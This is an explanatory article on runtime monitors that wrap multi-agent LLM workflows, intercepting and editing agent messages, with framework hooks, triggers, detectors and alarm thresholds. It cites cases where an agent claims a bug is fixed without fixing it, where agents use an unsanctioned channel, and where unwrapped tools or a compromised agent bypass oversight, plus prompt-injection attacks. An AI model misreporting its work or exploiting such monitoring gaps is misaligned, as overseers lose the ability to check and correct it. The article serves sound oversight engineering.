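# Runtime monitors that wrap multi-agent LLM workflows and edit agent responses

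## What a wrapping monitor is and what problem it addresses

A wrapping monitor is software that surrounds a group of cooperating language-model programs, reads the messages they send one another as they work, and may change a message before its recipient sees it. It is meant to keep one program from building on another's mistake. Chan, Yu and colleagues described the idea in this form in *AgentMonitor* (2024), and other groups have since built similar monitors.

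In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It produces messages or actions. A workflow consists of several agents, the connections that determine who sends messages to whom, and the rule that decides who acts next. A monitor is software outside the workflow that reads its messages during a run and may act on them. The monitor is non-invasive if engineers can attach it without changing the agents' code, their prompts (the written instructions), the weights of the underlying models (the numbers learned in training) or the connections between agents. A non-invasive monitor may still change how the workflow behaves.

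### One wrong line in a three-agent workflow

Consider a small workflow for writing software. A coder writes a Python function, a reviewer comments on it, and a tester writes tests for it. Messages run in a chain, coder → reviewer → tester, and the user receives the function together with its tests. The task is a function that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals on an account that starts empty, and returns `True` if the balance ever falls below zero. The coder sends this:

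```python
def overdrawn(amounts):
    total = 0
    for amount in amounts:
        total += amount
        if total < 0:
            return False
    return False
```

Line 6 should return `True`. Both return statements currently return `False`, so the function never reports an overdraft. For example, with the list `[10, -25]`, the balance falls to −15 and the function still returns `False`.

Suppose first that there is no monitor. The reviewer sees a loop that adds up the right amounts and a condition that checks the right thing, suggests a clearer variable name, and approves. The tester reads the function with the approval attached. It writes a test for `[10, -25]` and takes the expected answer, `False`, from the code, so the test passes. The user has a broken function, a favourable review and a test that confirms the error. This is error propagation, in which agents adopt a mistake from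 a message they read.

A reviewer can spot a fault and still accept the code. The function above is based on a case from the experiments in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which one agent pointed out a bug in the same line. The reply left the line unchanged but added a comment saying the bug had been corrected, and the first agent accepted the code. Errors can also spread through memory as well as direct messages. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a false statement that an agent saves to memory, where it can mislead every later agent that relies on it.

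Now add a monitor between the coder and the reviewer. It works in four steps:

1. Intercept. The monitor takes hold of the coder's message at a hook, a point in the running program where outside code can read or replace a message.
2. Judge. A trigger, which may be a fixed rule or another model, determines whether the message needs action.
3. Correct. An editor, a model that rewrites responses on the monitor's behalf, receives the message and changes line 6 to `return True`.
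4. Release. The monitor passes the corrected message on to the reviewer.

The coder sends the reviewer a working function in an ordinary message. The tester derives `True` as its expected answer for `[10, -25]`.

In the usual notation, A → B means that agent A's message goes to agent B. With a monitor that rewrites messages, this becomes A → editor → B. If the coder sends a message *m*, the reviewer receives *m* when the trigger does not fire and *E*(*m*) when it does, where *E* is the editor. A post-edit is a change of this kind made after an agent finishes its response and before any other agent receives it, so no other agent has yet built on the mistake. However, a post-edit can change only the message. If the coder had already used a tool to install the faulty function on a live server, the function would still be there after the message was corrected.

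Other monitors use the same cycle under different names and apply it to things other than messages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it Check, Decide, Inject in *AgentTether*, which wraps a single agent instead of a team and corrects it by adding text to what it reads next. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), the monitor acts after a programming agent has reasoned about its next action and before the action runs. If the monitor finds no sign that the agent has drifted off course, the action proceeds; otherwise, a separate advisor supplies a correction. The design deliberately separates judging from correcting, because a single model that does both will base its advice on its own verdict, which may be wrong. Lin and colleagues intercept what agents receive from tools and memory, as well as the messages between agents.

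### How it differs from logging, blocking, peer review and retraining

Logging attaches at many of the same points as a monitor. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes tracing, which is on by default in the company's toolkit for building agents and can produce a structured record of each run's model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes two products, AgentOps and LangSmith, that wrap the functions through which an agent calls its model and send the resulting records to a hosted service. In both cases the message passes through unchanged. A log would let an engineer find line 6 the next morning, long after the tester had written its test around it. Lin and colleagues likewise object that research on failure attribution identifies the step that caused a failure only after the run has failed. A monitor can still use records, though. The one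 built by Zhao and colleagues only watches the first run; if that run fails, it diagnoses the cause from the record and uses the diagnosis to guide the next attempt.

A filter acts during the run, but it can only allow or block. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as having exactly two responses to an agent's request, allowed and denied. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a check that detects a violation blocks execution by default, although a developer can suppress the block and handle the violation in other code. Blocking suits cases where doing nothing is acceptable, such as when an agent asks to delete a customer's records. It suits the running example badly, because a filter could keep the faulty function away from the reviewer but would leave the reviewer with nothing to review. An editor can supply the missing `True`, but the same ability lets it supply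 something wrong, which a filter cannot do.

Existing guardrails also tend to run at different points in the workflow than a wrapping monitor does. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool checks are available between those points, and an output guardrail can redact text as well as reject it. But in the coder's chain, neither agent-level guardrail would check the message from coder to reviewer, where the error starts to spread.

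Peer review is harder to separate from monitoring, because the running example already contains a reviewer. That reviewer is part of the workflow. It has a turn, the other agents receive its comments, and the team's designer decided what it should look for. A monitor works from outside the conversation, so it has no turn and the agents need no instructions for dealing with it. Huang and colleagues built one mechanism of each kind. Their Challenger adds text to every agent's profile, the description of its role, that lets the agent challenge the messages it receives. Their Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts all messages between the others, checks them and corrects errors. By the definitions used here, the Inspector is a monitor, even though it is a language model with a role, while the Challenger is a redesign of the team.

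A monitor sees the message earlier than the reviewer does and can change it without first persuading the coder, but this does not make it a better judge of code. Huang and colleagues observe that most current multi-agent systems run all their agents on the same model. A monitor that also runs on that model may well miss line 6 for the same reason the reviewer did.

Retraining works on the source of the error. An engineer collects examples of good code and adjusts the coder's weights, hoping for fewer lines like line 6 in every later run. A monitor leaves the coder just as prone to the mistake and has to catch each occurrence, which takes an extra check and sometimes an extra model call. Where a fault is frequent and the owner has access to the weights, retraining may be more economical. Its weakness is durability. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues,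 2025), teams with agents in production or pilot use reported that retraining takes substantial effort and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes version. Fourteen of the 20 teams interviewed did no retraining.

### Why wrap a workflow instead of rebuilding it

If a single team owns the coder, reviewer and tester agents, and the coder keeps making the same mistake, it usually makes sense to change the coder's prompt. A wrapping monitor is useful when that is impossible or difficult.

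It is impossible when the agent belongs to someone else. Suppose an outside firm supplies the coder, and the team reaches it through Agent2Agent, an open protocol by which one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the client does not get its tools, memory, model or internal plan. The client does get, among other things, a description of the agent, the state of the task and whatever the agent returns. The team can then correct only the returned function. Huang and colleagues describe this situation, in which companies in different fields each produce expert agents, so a workflow contains agents from several sources, some of them faulty, and nobody controls the whole.

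Closed models raise a similar obstacle, because a team that wrote the coder's prompt may still have no access to the weights of the model behind it. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025 used closed-source models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that most depend on a small set of closed models and that 23 of the products were fully closed. Outsiders have a reason to wrap closed products because they cannot rebuild them, but a product that runs several agents internally may also hide the messages between those agents. A monitor can then work only on the product's inputs and outputs.

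Even a team that controls every part of a workflow may hesitate to change it once it works. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, tests and surrounding code become fitted to the behaviour of one model, so a newer model can break a working workflow. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. Rewriting the coder's prompt to prevent errors like the one in line 6 could disrupt the many functions it already writes correctly, and the team would have to test them all again. A monitor appears to avoid this problem because it leaves the tested parts unchanged. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for testing multi-agent systems, describes the common practice of adding controls such as budget limits and content filters on top of an agent that a team has already validated. It also warns that when such controls are entangled with the rest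 of the system, small changes to them can silently alter the system's behaviour.

The remaining reason is scale. A bank might run 40 workflows, from different departments and on different software, and want one rule for all of them, such as that no message may contain a customer's account number. Writing the rule into each agent's prompt would take hundreds of edits, and the wording could vary between them. Augé and colleagues instead have engineers define a control once and apply it across agents. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that the software agents run on keeps changing and that an organisation cannot restart its oversight each time, so it proposes one common contract with an adapter for each runtime. Standardisation by other means looks unlikely for now, given that 17 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents on custom code instead of a shared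 framework.

Wrapping has a security drawback. *AgentKernel* points out that when the oversight code runs in the same process as the agents, a compromised agent can in principle bypass it. This matters a good deal if an attacker controls the coder, but little for an honest mistake such as line 6, where the coder isn't trying to evade correction.

### Unchanged code, changed behaviour

Chan and colleagues write that their monitor can edit what agents receive and produce "without affecting the original execution". This is a fair description of the software, since the reviewer in the running example has the same prompt, weights and place in the chain whether or not a monitor is present. The claim cannot be true of the run, though, because the reviewer has read a different function and will write a different review. The purpose of an edit is to change what happens downstream.

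Augé and colleagues set two requirements for controls that a team adds to a validated system. A control must leave the agents' behaviour unchanged when it does not fire, and its action must be safe and predictable when it does. (The theory of runtime enforcement has a stricter notion of what a monitor must preserve, called transparency.) A filter can meet the second requirement fairly easily because it only refuses. That requirement is the harder one for an editor, because its output is new text from a language model, and the next agent will treat that text as another agent's work.

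Suppose that the coder had written line 6 correctly, but the editor misread the task as asking whether the account stays in credit. The editor would swap `True` and `False` throughout and release the result. The reviewer would then receive a faulty function that appears to come from the coder, and the error would reach the tester by the same route as before, in a run that would have succeeded without the monitor. Zhao and colleagues also warn that intervening too often can derail a task even if no single correction is wrong. Whether a monitor improves a workflow therefore depends on how many failing runs it fixes and how many successful runs it breaks, and neither number can be determined by inspecting the agents' code, which the monitor leaves unchanged.

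## How the monitor attaches without changing the agents' code

The coder in the running example produces its message by running a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a response. A Python program can swap one function for another while it runs, so a developer can add a monitor without opening the file that defines the coder. Programmers call this wrapping:

```python
def attach(agent, monitor):
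    original_reply = agent.reply

    def monitored_reply(messages):
        response = original_reply(messages)
        replacement = monitor.review(agent.name, messages, response)
        if replacement is None:
            return response
        return replacement

    agent.reply = monitored_reply
```

`attach` first saves the coder's own function as `original_reply`. It then defines a new function, `monitored_reply`, and on the last line replaces the original with it. From then on, the framework runs `monitored_reply` whenever it needs a response from the coder. `monitored_reply` calls the original function with the same messages, then passes the response to the monitor. The coder's prompt, model and tools work as before. If the monitor returns nothing, the coder's response goes out unchanged. Otherwise the monitor's replacement goes out, and the framework cannot distinguish it from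 the coder's own response.

`monitored_reply` needs the saved reference because `agent.reply` now points to `monitored_reply` itself. If it looked up `agent.reply` each time, it would call itself until the program crashed. Any part of the program that stored its own reference to the coder's function before `attach` ran will keep calling the unmonitored version.

### AgentMonitor's one-line registration

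Chan and colleagues package this technique so that developers can apply it with one line of code. Their sample program creates three agents as usual with an existing framework, creates a monitor object and passes all three agents to its `register` function in a single call. The rest of the program stays the same. The wrapper handles each agent's inputs and outputs, so the monitor can edit either. It also records both, and a statistical model uses the records to predict how well a team of agents will score on a task.

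This design is explicitly modeled on PEFT and OpenDelta, two libraries that adapt large neural networks by attaching small trainable parts and leaving the original structure unchanged. This takes much less compute than retraining all the weights. PEFT needs only one line of code, after which the training program runs as before. The post-edit is based on one of these parts, the adapter, which takes a layer's output and passes on an altered version.

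An editor resembles an adapter more in how it attaches than in what it does. An adapter normally takes a list of numbers and returns one of the same length, so the next layer can always process the result. Training also adjusts the adapter to improve the whole network's performance on its task. An editor may return text in a form that the next agent cannot use, and wrapping it around an agent does not train it.

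The single line also works only if the library wraps the right function, and each framework arranges its agents differently. According to *autogen_core*, Microsoft's reference for its AutoGen framework, only the runtime should call an agent's `on_message` function, which handles an incoming message and returns the response. Microsoft marks that function as final in its base class and asks developers not to override the underlying function in agents that sort messages by type. Python does not enforce such marks, so a wrapper would still work, but it would depend on internal code that a later version could change, which makes an official hook safer where one exists.

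### Three places to attach

At the reply function, the monitor can read everything the agent received and its final response, and it can replace that response before anyone else gets it. In a single turn, the coder might call its model five times, run a test and write a file, but the monitor does not observe these intermediate steps, which are finished by the time the reply function returns. The wrapper above also has no access to the message's destination, so it cannot correct the reviewer's copy while leaving another recipient's copy unchanged.

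A monitor can attach to the framework's message layer, the code that carries messages between agents. In AutoGen, a developer can give the runtime a list of intervention handlers when creating it. Each handler can define `on_send` for direct messages, `on_publish` for broadcasts and `on_response` for replies. `on_send` receives the message with its sender and recipient, so a rule can apply only to messages from the coder to the reviewer. `on_publish` receives no recipient, and an edit there reaches every subscriber. Because the handlers belong to the runtime, they cover all the agents it serves. They don't cover the model and tool calls that an agent makes on its own, or anything agents exchange by another route, such as a shared file.

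A proxy sits further out, between an agent and a server the agent depends on. The developer points the agent at the proxy's address, and the proxy forwards each request to the real server. A proxy in front of a model can read and change the whole prompt and the whole answer, even if the agent's code is closed, as long as someone can change the address the agent uses. However, the model's answer may be a tool call, or a draft that the agent later discards. The proxy may also be unable to identify which agent made a request or who will read the result.

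A proxy in front of a tool server can stop or alter an action before it takes effect, which monitors in the other two positions often cannot do. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes proxies of this kind for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and for Agent2Agent. The system, AgenticRV, can only observe at some points, while at others it can hold an operation until the monitor decides. It can hold an outgoing tool call and allow, block or replace it, but it can only observe the tool's result. Likewise, it can replace a request to a remote agent but only read the response. A team that gets its coding agent from an outside firm could therefore use this proxy to change its requests, but would have to correct the returned function in its own code.

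Ferrando also tested how a monitor performs when it has only the tool traffic that passes through a proxy. An agent could send an incident report only after someone had approved it. The approval happened inside the workflow, while the report went out through MCP. Of eight attempts to send a report, six broke a rule and two were legitimate. With data from both the workflow and MCP, the monitor blocked the six and allowed the two. With MCP traffic alone, it had no evidence of approval and blocked all eight. The test was small and scripted, with no language model choosing the actions, but a monitor that edits requests at a tool proxy would have the same problem, because it would have to correct them without the conversation that explains them.

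Attaching a monitor adds little time to a workflow. In Ferrando's measurements, a minimal workflow took 0.22 milliseconds on its own, 0.92 with the instrumentation and 1.33 with one monitor that returned its answer immediately. A monitor that consults a language model will spend far longer waiting for the model.

### Which framework hooks can replace a message

Some hooks let outside code read a message but not change it. The current documentation for six frameworks describes hooks that can replace a message, hooks that can only add to it, and hooks that can only stop the run. The relevant pages are the AutoGen reference, Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* (for its newer Agent Framework), AG2's *Hooks* (for a framework that grew out of AutoGen), LangChain's *Custom middleware*, Google's *Types of Callbacks* (for its Agent Development Kit, or ADK), and OpenAI's *Guardrails* (for its Agents SDK).

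| Framework | Hook | What it can do to a response or message |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | `on_send`, `on_publish`, `on_response` | Replace or drop the message |
| Agent Framework | Agent middleware | Replace the agent's response |
| AG2 | `process_message_before_send` | Replace the message permanently |
| LangChain | `wrap_model_call` | Replace the model's response |
| LangChain | `after_model` | Add a new message |
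| Google ADK | `after_model_callback` | Replace the model's response |
| Google ADK | `after_agent_callback` | Add content after the response |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Output guardrail on an agent | Stop the run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Output guardrail on a tool | Replace the tool's output with a rejection message |

The two ADK hooks are easy to confuse, but a monitor that has to replace text needs `after_model_callback`. The other hook, `after_agent_callback`, runs when the coder has finished its turn. By then the agent may have called its model several times and sent out several events, so Google allows the callback only to append. If the monitor used it to correct the code, the reviewer would receive the faulty function followed by the corrected one. In the sample code on the same page, the callback's output is described as "replacing original output", but according to the explanation underneath,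 it adds another event. `after_model_callback` runs after every model call, so the monitor must work out which of those responses is the coder's actual message.

LangChain has a similar pair of hooks. `wrap_model_call` wraps the model call and returns the response, so it can substitute a different one. LangChain merges whatever `after_model` returns into the agent's stored state, adding new messages to the existing ones. An engineer who chose `after_model` for its name could therefore leave both versions of `overdrawn` in the conversation.

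OpenAI's agent-level guardrails do not suit a monitor that edits responses. The guardrail function returns a verdict and some accompanying information. If the verdict is a violation, the software raises an error and halts the run, so the code that handles the error has to supply any redacted version. As the previous section noted, these guardrails also skip the messages in the middle of a chain. A tool guardrail can replace the tool's output with a message the developer chooses, but its purpose is to reject that output. It also acts on tool calls, and the coder's message to the reviewer is not a tool call.

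When several pieces of outside code share a hook, their order can determine whether the monitor works. In LangChain, the first piece of middleware in the list wraps all the others, so it handles the response last. A monitor further down the list may approve a message that middleware earlier in the list then changes. ADK runs a list of callbacks in order and stops at the first one that returns a result, so a monitor late in the list may never run. If the monitor is placed early, the callbacks after it don't run whenever it makes an edit.

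A monitor that only reads messages is much easier to move between frameworks than one that edits them. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) translates activity in different frameworks into one short list of events, such as an agent starting, a model call and a tool use. The paper applies this method to seven applications on two platforms to detect failures, without changing any messages. Editors have no such common set of events to work with. Ferrando's software supports LangGraph, the system on which LangChain's agents run, and can hold a call to an entire workflow or to a guarded tool, but it can only observe the output of each step inside the workflow. If the coder were one of those steps, this monitor could detect the error in line 6 but could not correct it there.

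### Where attachment fails

Many frameworks stream a response, sending it in pieces as the model writes it. If a monitor has to see a whole function before judging it, the recipient will already have the function by then. Microsoft's sample middleware for streaming passes on each piece as it arrives and assembles the complete response afterwards. In the C# version of Agent Framework, a developer who supplies only non-streaming middleware can edit the output, but the framework then stops streaming. A single middleware function shared by both modes preserves streaming but cannot alter the output. Waiting for the full text adds little delay between agents, because the reviewer can't start until it has the whole function, but a user watching the last agent's answer appear will notice the wait.

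A wrapper may also edit a response after the agent has saved the original. If the coder's reply function saves its response to the conversation history before returning it, the reviewer receives the edited version while the coder's history still contains `return False`. If the reviewer then asks about line 6, the two agents will be discussing different code. An ADK hook intended for modifying events had this fault. The hook ran after the framework had saved the event, so an edit appeared in the live stream but not in the stored history. Google has since moved the hook ahead of the save.

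In AG2, the choice of hook determines which agents keep an edit. The `process_message_before_send` hook runs before the framework stores the message, so both agents keep the edited text. The `process_last_received_message` hook changes only the recipient's copy. In AG2's demonstration, one agent asks why the sky is blue, the hook changes "blue" to "red", and the other agent explains red sunsets, while the first agent's record still contains the original question. Edits made through a third hook, `process_all_messages_before_reply`, appear to persist in AG2's own example, although AG2 describes them as lasting for a single reply. In the printed output, a prefix that the hook adds to a message appears once on the first turn and twice on the second, probably because the sample function modifies the stored message directly. Editing a copy of the message avoids this.

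An edit can be correct and still break the message's format. Agents often exchange structured objects with named fields, and an editor that returns plain text discards that structure. AutoGen agents can choose how to handle a message by its type. If the coder sends a code object and the editor releases a string, the reviewer may have no handler for it. By default, AutoGen then logs this and continues, so the corrected function would be lost without an error. Google explains that an event in ADK can also carry changes to stored data and specify which agent runs next. A replacement event that contains only the corrected text could therefore end the chain before the tester's turn. The safest approach is to edit one text field, copy the others unchanged and check the result against the expected format before releasing it.

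Agents that run in parallel can receive different edits of the same message. Suppose the coder sends its function to the reviewer and tester at the same time, as two direct messages. The handler runs once for each message, and if it calls a language model for a correction each time, the two calls may produce different functions. The tester would then test code that the reviewer never read. Editing once, at the coder's reply function or on a broadcast, avoids this.

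A monitor that tracks earlier events can also make mistakes when agents work on several tasks at once. When Ferrando removed the label that tied each event to its incident, the monitor let through one of the six forbidden reports, because approval for one incident now counted for another. Ferrando's proof that a monitor can prevent every unsafe action assumes that checks and actions happen one at a time and that every action passes through a monitored point. The proof covers only allowing and blocking actions, so a replacement action would need its own check.

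OpenAI runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used its tools when a guardrail finds a violation. A developer can make the guardrail finish first, but the agent then starts later.

One-line registration covers the agents on the list, but a workflow may create others later. A coder agent facing a large task might start a helper, and if the helper is a new object with its own reply function, it will be unwrapped. AutoGen normally creates agents from factories, functions that build an agent when the runtime needs one, so there may be no agent to wrap at registration time. Microsoft discourages retrieving the agent object from the runtime, and doing so fails if the agent runs on another machine. The developer can instead wrap the factory or attach the monitor to the message layer. In ADK, a plugin serves the same purpose. The developer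 registers it on the runner, the object that executes the whole workflow, and Google recommends plugins over individual callbacks for safety rules.

The monitor can fail, for example when the editor's model does not respond in time. Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.handler*, part of the reference for an open-source agent toolkit, lists three settings for this. The default passes the error on, which stops the run. The other two either treat the failure as a refusal or log it and continue as if the monitor had approved. With the last setting, a failed editor lets the coder's original message through, errors included. Developers can also cause this by accident. In AutoGen, a handler that returns nothing triggers a warning and leaves the message unchanged. The wrapper at the start of this section also leaves the message unchanged, but gives no warning.

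The hardest gap to find is a channel that nobody wrapped. OpenAI's tool guardrails cover developer-defined functions but skip OpenAI-hosted tools and the built-in shell and file-editing tools. According to a newer version of OpenAI's guide, they also skip handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. A coder with the built-in shell could therefore write the faulty function to a disk that the tester reads, without triggering any of these checks. Coverage can also depend on how the program starts a run. In Pydantic's agent library, the hook that wraps each step works when the program calls `agent.run()` but not when the program loops over the steps itself. Ferrando's demonstration contacted its language model through a plain web request, which the LangGraph hooks do not record.

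Agents may also communicate in ways their designers didn't plan. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board. A monitor on the official connections between agents cannot record these messages, so even a complete record from every hook does not rule out other communication.

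## How the monitor decides which messages need attention

Most messages in a workflow need no correction, so a monitor uses a trigger to pick out the ones that do. Fixed rules are the fastest triggers and run in microseconds or milliseconds. Statistical detectors are somewhat slower, and a language model that judges each message takes seconds. A slower trigger can take more of a message's meaning into account, but it is not always more accurate.

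| Trigger | Input | Output | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One message or tool call | Match or no match | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Temporal rule | The sequence of events so far | Allowed or not allowed at this point | Wrong content in a permitted sequence |
| Anomaly detector | Measurements and text from a run | A score for how unusual the run is | Faults that resemble normal work |
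| Language-model judge | A message and any context the monitor supplies | A verdict, often with a reason | Faults that only missing evidence would reveal |

### Fixed rules and rules about order

A fixed rule tests for a condition a programmer specified in advance. For example, a rule could flag any function whose return statements all give the same value. It would catch the faulty `overdrawn` but miss a version that swapped `True` and `False`.

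*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing such rules. For agents that write code, testing a rule's conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds, in runs that lasted about 25 seconds. The paper also warns of overfitting, where a rule fits the cases its author had in mind too closely to work well on others.

A temporal rule depends on what happened earlier. Ferrando gives the example of an agent that may repair a computer system only after a recent approval and a recent backup:

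repair ⇒ (approval within the last 6 steps) and (backup within the last 3 steps)

Ferrando combined this rule, which also barred reports labelled as secret, with a separate check on the text and destination of each report. In a scripted test with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had mislabelled as harmless. The report check missed two repairs, one without approval and one with an approval that was too old. Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

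Small choices in a temporal rule can change its verdicts. The steps in Ferrando's rule are the events that reach the monitor, so a developer who filters out routine events to save time also makes old approvals look recent. If a rule requires that no unapproved request has ever occurred, a single attempt violates it permanently, and the monitor will then block even approved requests. A rule that checks only whether the current request is allowed avoids this problem. In the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules can use tool outputs only from past steps, so a rule cannot depend on the result of the call it is checking.

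Fast rules may also select the wrong cases. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a rule-based monitor on single agents with simulated tools. The monitor withheld an answer after the agent's second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the language model took 3.6 seconds. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%.

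Those figures relied on a crude text match to decide which answers were wrong. When Gurram rescored the same runs by checking the agents' tool calls and answers against the correct tool outputs, the small advantage over chance disappeared. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. In a control run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones, because the agent got 70% of all tasks wrong in the control run. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of tasks, but the result gives no reason to think that the monitor picked out wrong answers better than chance.

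The number rule performed especially badly under the original scoring, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The rule about failed calls did better, but it rarely fired once the agents could see the correct format for a call. It also missed calls that were correctly formatted but wrong. When Gurram changed one detail of a tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester, the rule fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the same tasks unaltered. A monitor that intervenes often will catch many faults by chance, so any trigger should be compared with random selection at the same rate.

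### Comparing a run with normal runs

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags those that differ, so nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. Solomon and colleagues built one on the shared list of events described in the previous section. It uses measurements such as how long each agent took, how much text it processed and how many tools it used. It also uses the text the models wrote, converted into numbers that represent its meaning.

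Each input goes to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The training runs contain no faults, so the network reconstructs normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. A third autoencoder combines the compressed data from the first two.

Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 fault-free runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of real-estate agents, on the CrewAI and LangGraph platforms. They then tested the detector on sets of 200 runs, half of them faulty, so random guessing would be right half the time. On the CrewAI applications, they also compared the detector with a judge running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer models now outperform.

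| Fault | Accuracy of combined detector | Accuracy of language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| False information planted in memory | 47.7% | 79.7% |

The detector took an average of 0.057 seconds per decision, about 148 times faster than the fastest language-model approach. It did best on the web-page attack, which made agents go in loops and so changed the measurements. For planted information it was no better than guessing, probably because an agent does much the same work whether the record it reads is true or false. The error in line 6 would be hard to detect for the same reason, since a function with the wrong return value has the same length as the correct one and takes the same time to write.

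On average, the detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs and flagged 26.7% of normal ones. Faults are usually rarer in practice than in the test sets, so a larger share of alarms would be false. If 100 runs in 1,000 were faulty, these rates would produce about 77 correct alarms and 240 false ones. Solomon and colleagues therefore pass flagged runs to a language model that classifies the fault or dismisses the alarm. This step cuts the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average.

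The detector can also score the record of a run instead of a single message. An alarm then doesn't identify the message to edit, so a second language model searches the record for the agent that introduced the fault. By then it may be too late for a post-edit. *CatchBench* (2026) tests how early failures become visible. Using only the first quarter of each run, one method scored a failing run worse than a successful one about 74% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple baseline and 50% for guessing.

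### Asking a language model

A language-model judge can reason about what a message means. Given the task and the coder's function, it could trace the function line by line on the list `[10, -25]` and find the missed overdraft. Whether it does depends on the model, the instructions and the evidence it receives. AgentDropoutV2, for example, gives its judge a checklist of known errors.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, organise that evidence as a graph. The nodes are agents and tools, and the edges are messages and tool calls. Before a run, the system draws every connection that the workflow allows. During the run, it records the connections the agents actually use and checks the graph at three levels:

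- Node checks look for agents or tools acting outside their roles, for example through a tool call that the agent has no permission to make.
- Edge checks examine the content that passes between nodes, mainly for hidden instructions.
- Path checks compare the sequence of steps with a library of known attack routes.

The monitor uses simple rules to handle permissions and language models to judge content. If a path looks suspicious, the models check its nodes and edges again with a stricter setting. If they still find nothing wrong, the case goes to a human. A language model drafts the list of risky paths and security experts revise it, because He and colleagues found that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause too many false alarms.

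One case study used an email assistant with three agents. In one attack, an email tricked the assistant into sending false information to other people. The message went from the classifier to the responder and then out through the email tool. A legitimate automatic reply takes the same route, so the attack could be detected from the message's content and the recipient's address, but not from its path. The system detected this attack, another that tried to extract calendar details, and one on Microsoft's Magentic-One in which a request for a summary contained malicious code. These case studies show that the three levels can complement one another, but they do not establish how often the system would miss an attack or interrupt normal work.

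Judges miss real errors and flag normal runs. In the tests by Solomon and colleagues, the judge caught only 21% of hallucinations, yet it flagged 87% of normal runs in the web-page test. One cause is missing evidence. When Gurram inserted a wrong detail into the first tool call, the true error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but the rate measured by a panel of three judges rose only from 67.2% to 69.7%. The judges had a description of the task but not the correct tool output, so they could not reliably tell a temperature for Manchester from one for London. The judges' instructions also mattered. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

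### Forecasting how a team will score

AgentMonitor trains a predictor on its records to forecast a team's score, not to flag individual messages. Chan and colleagues designed it so that developers can compare teams without running each one on the full set of tasks.

The predictor's first inputs are two scores that a language model gives each agent. The personal score measures how well the agent followed its own instructions, and the collective score measures how much it helped the team. An agent told to write nonsense could have a high personal score and a low collective score. The other inputs describe the team, including the capability of each agent's model and graph measures such as the number of connections and how central each agent is. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, learns to predict the team's score from these inputs.

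Chan and colleagues designed five teams, one of which has a coder, a reviewer and a tester, as in the running example. They varied which of three models each agent used and tested the teams on coding, general knowledge and mathematics, which gave 1,796 configurations. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the configurations is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. When the training data included the same teams and tasks, the correlation was 0.89. For a team design or task absent from the training data, it averaged about 0.58.

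The forecast could help a developer decide which workflows most need a monitor, but it could not pick out line 6. The scores are averages over many tasks, and a strong team can still produce a faulty function.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Detectors and some judges return a score, and the monitor needs a threshold to turn that score into a decision. One way to set it is to decide what share of good runs the monitor may interrupt. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal risk control. A separate model scores the output after every step, with higher scores for safer output, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

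To calibrate the threshold, the developer collects *n* runs that ended well and counts how many of them, *k*, each possible threshold would have flagged. If ε is the accepted false-alarm rate, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 allows for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. With 199 good runs and an accepted rate of 5%, *k* + 1 can be at most 10, so the threshold may flag up to nine of them. A higher threshold would catch more faults but flag too many good runs.

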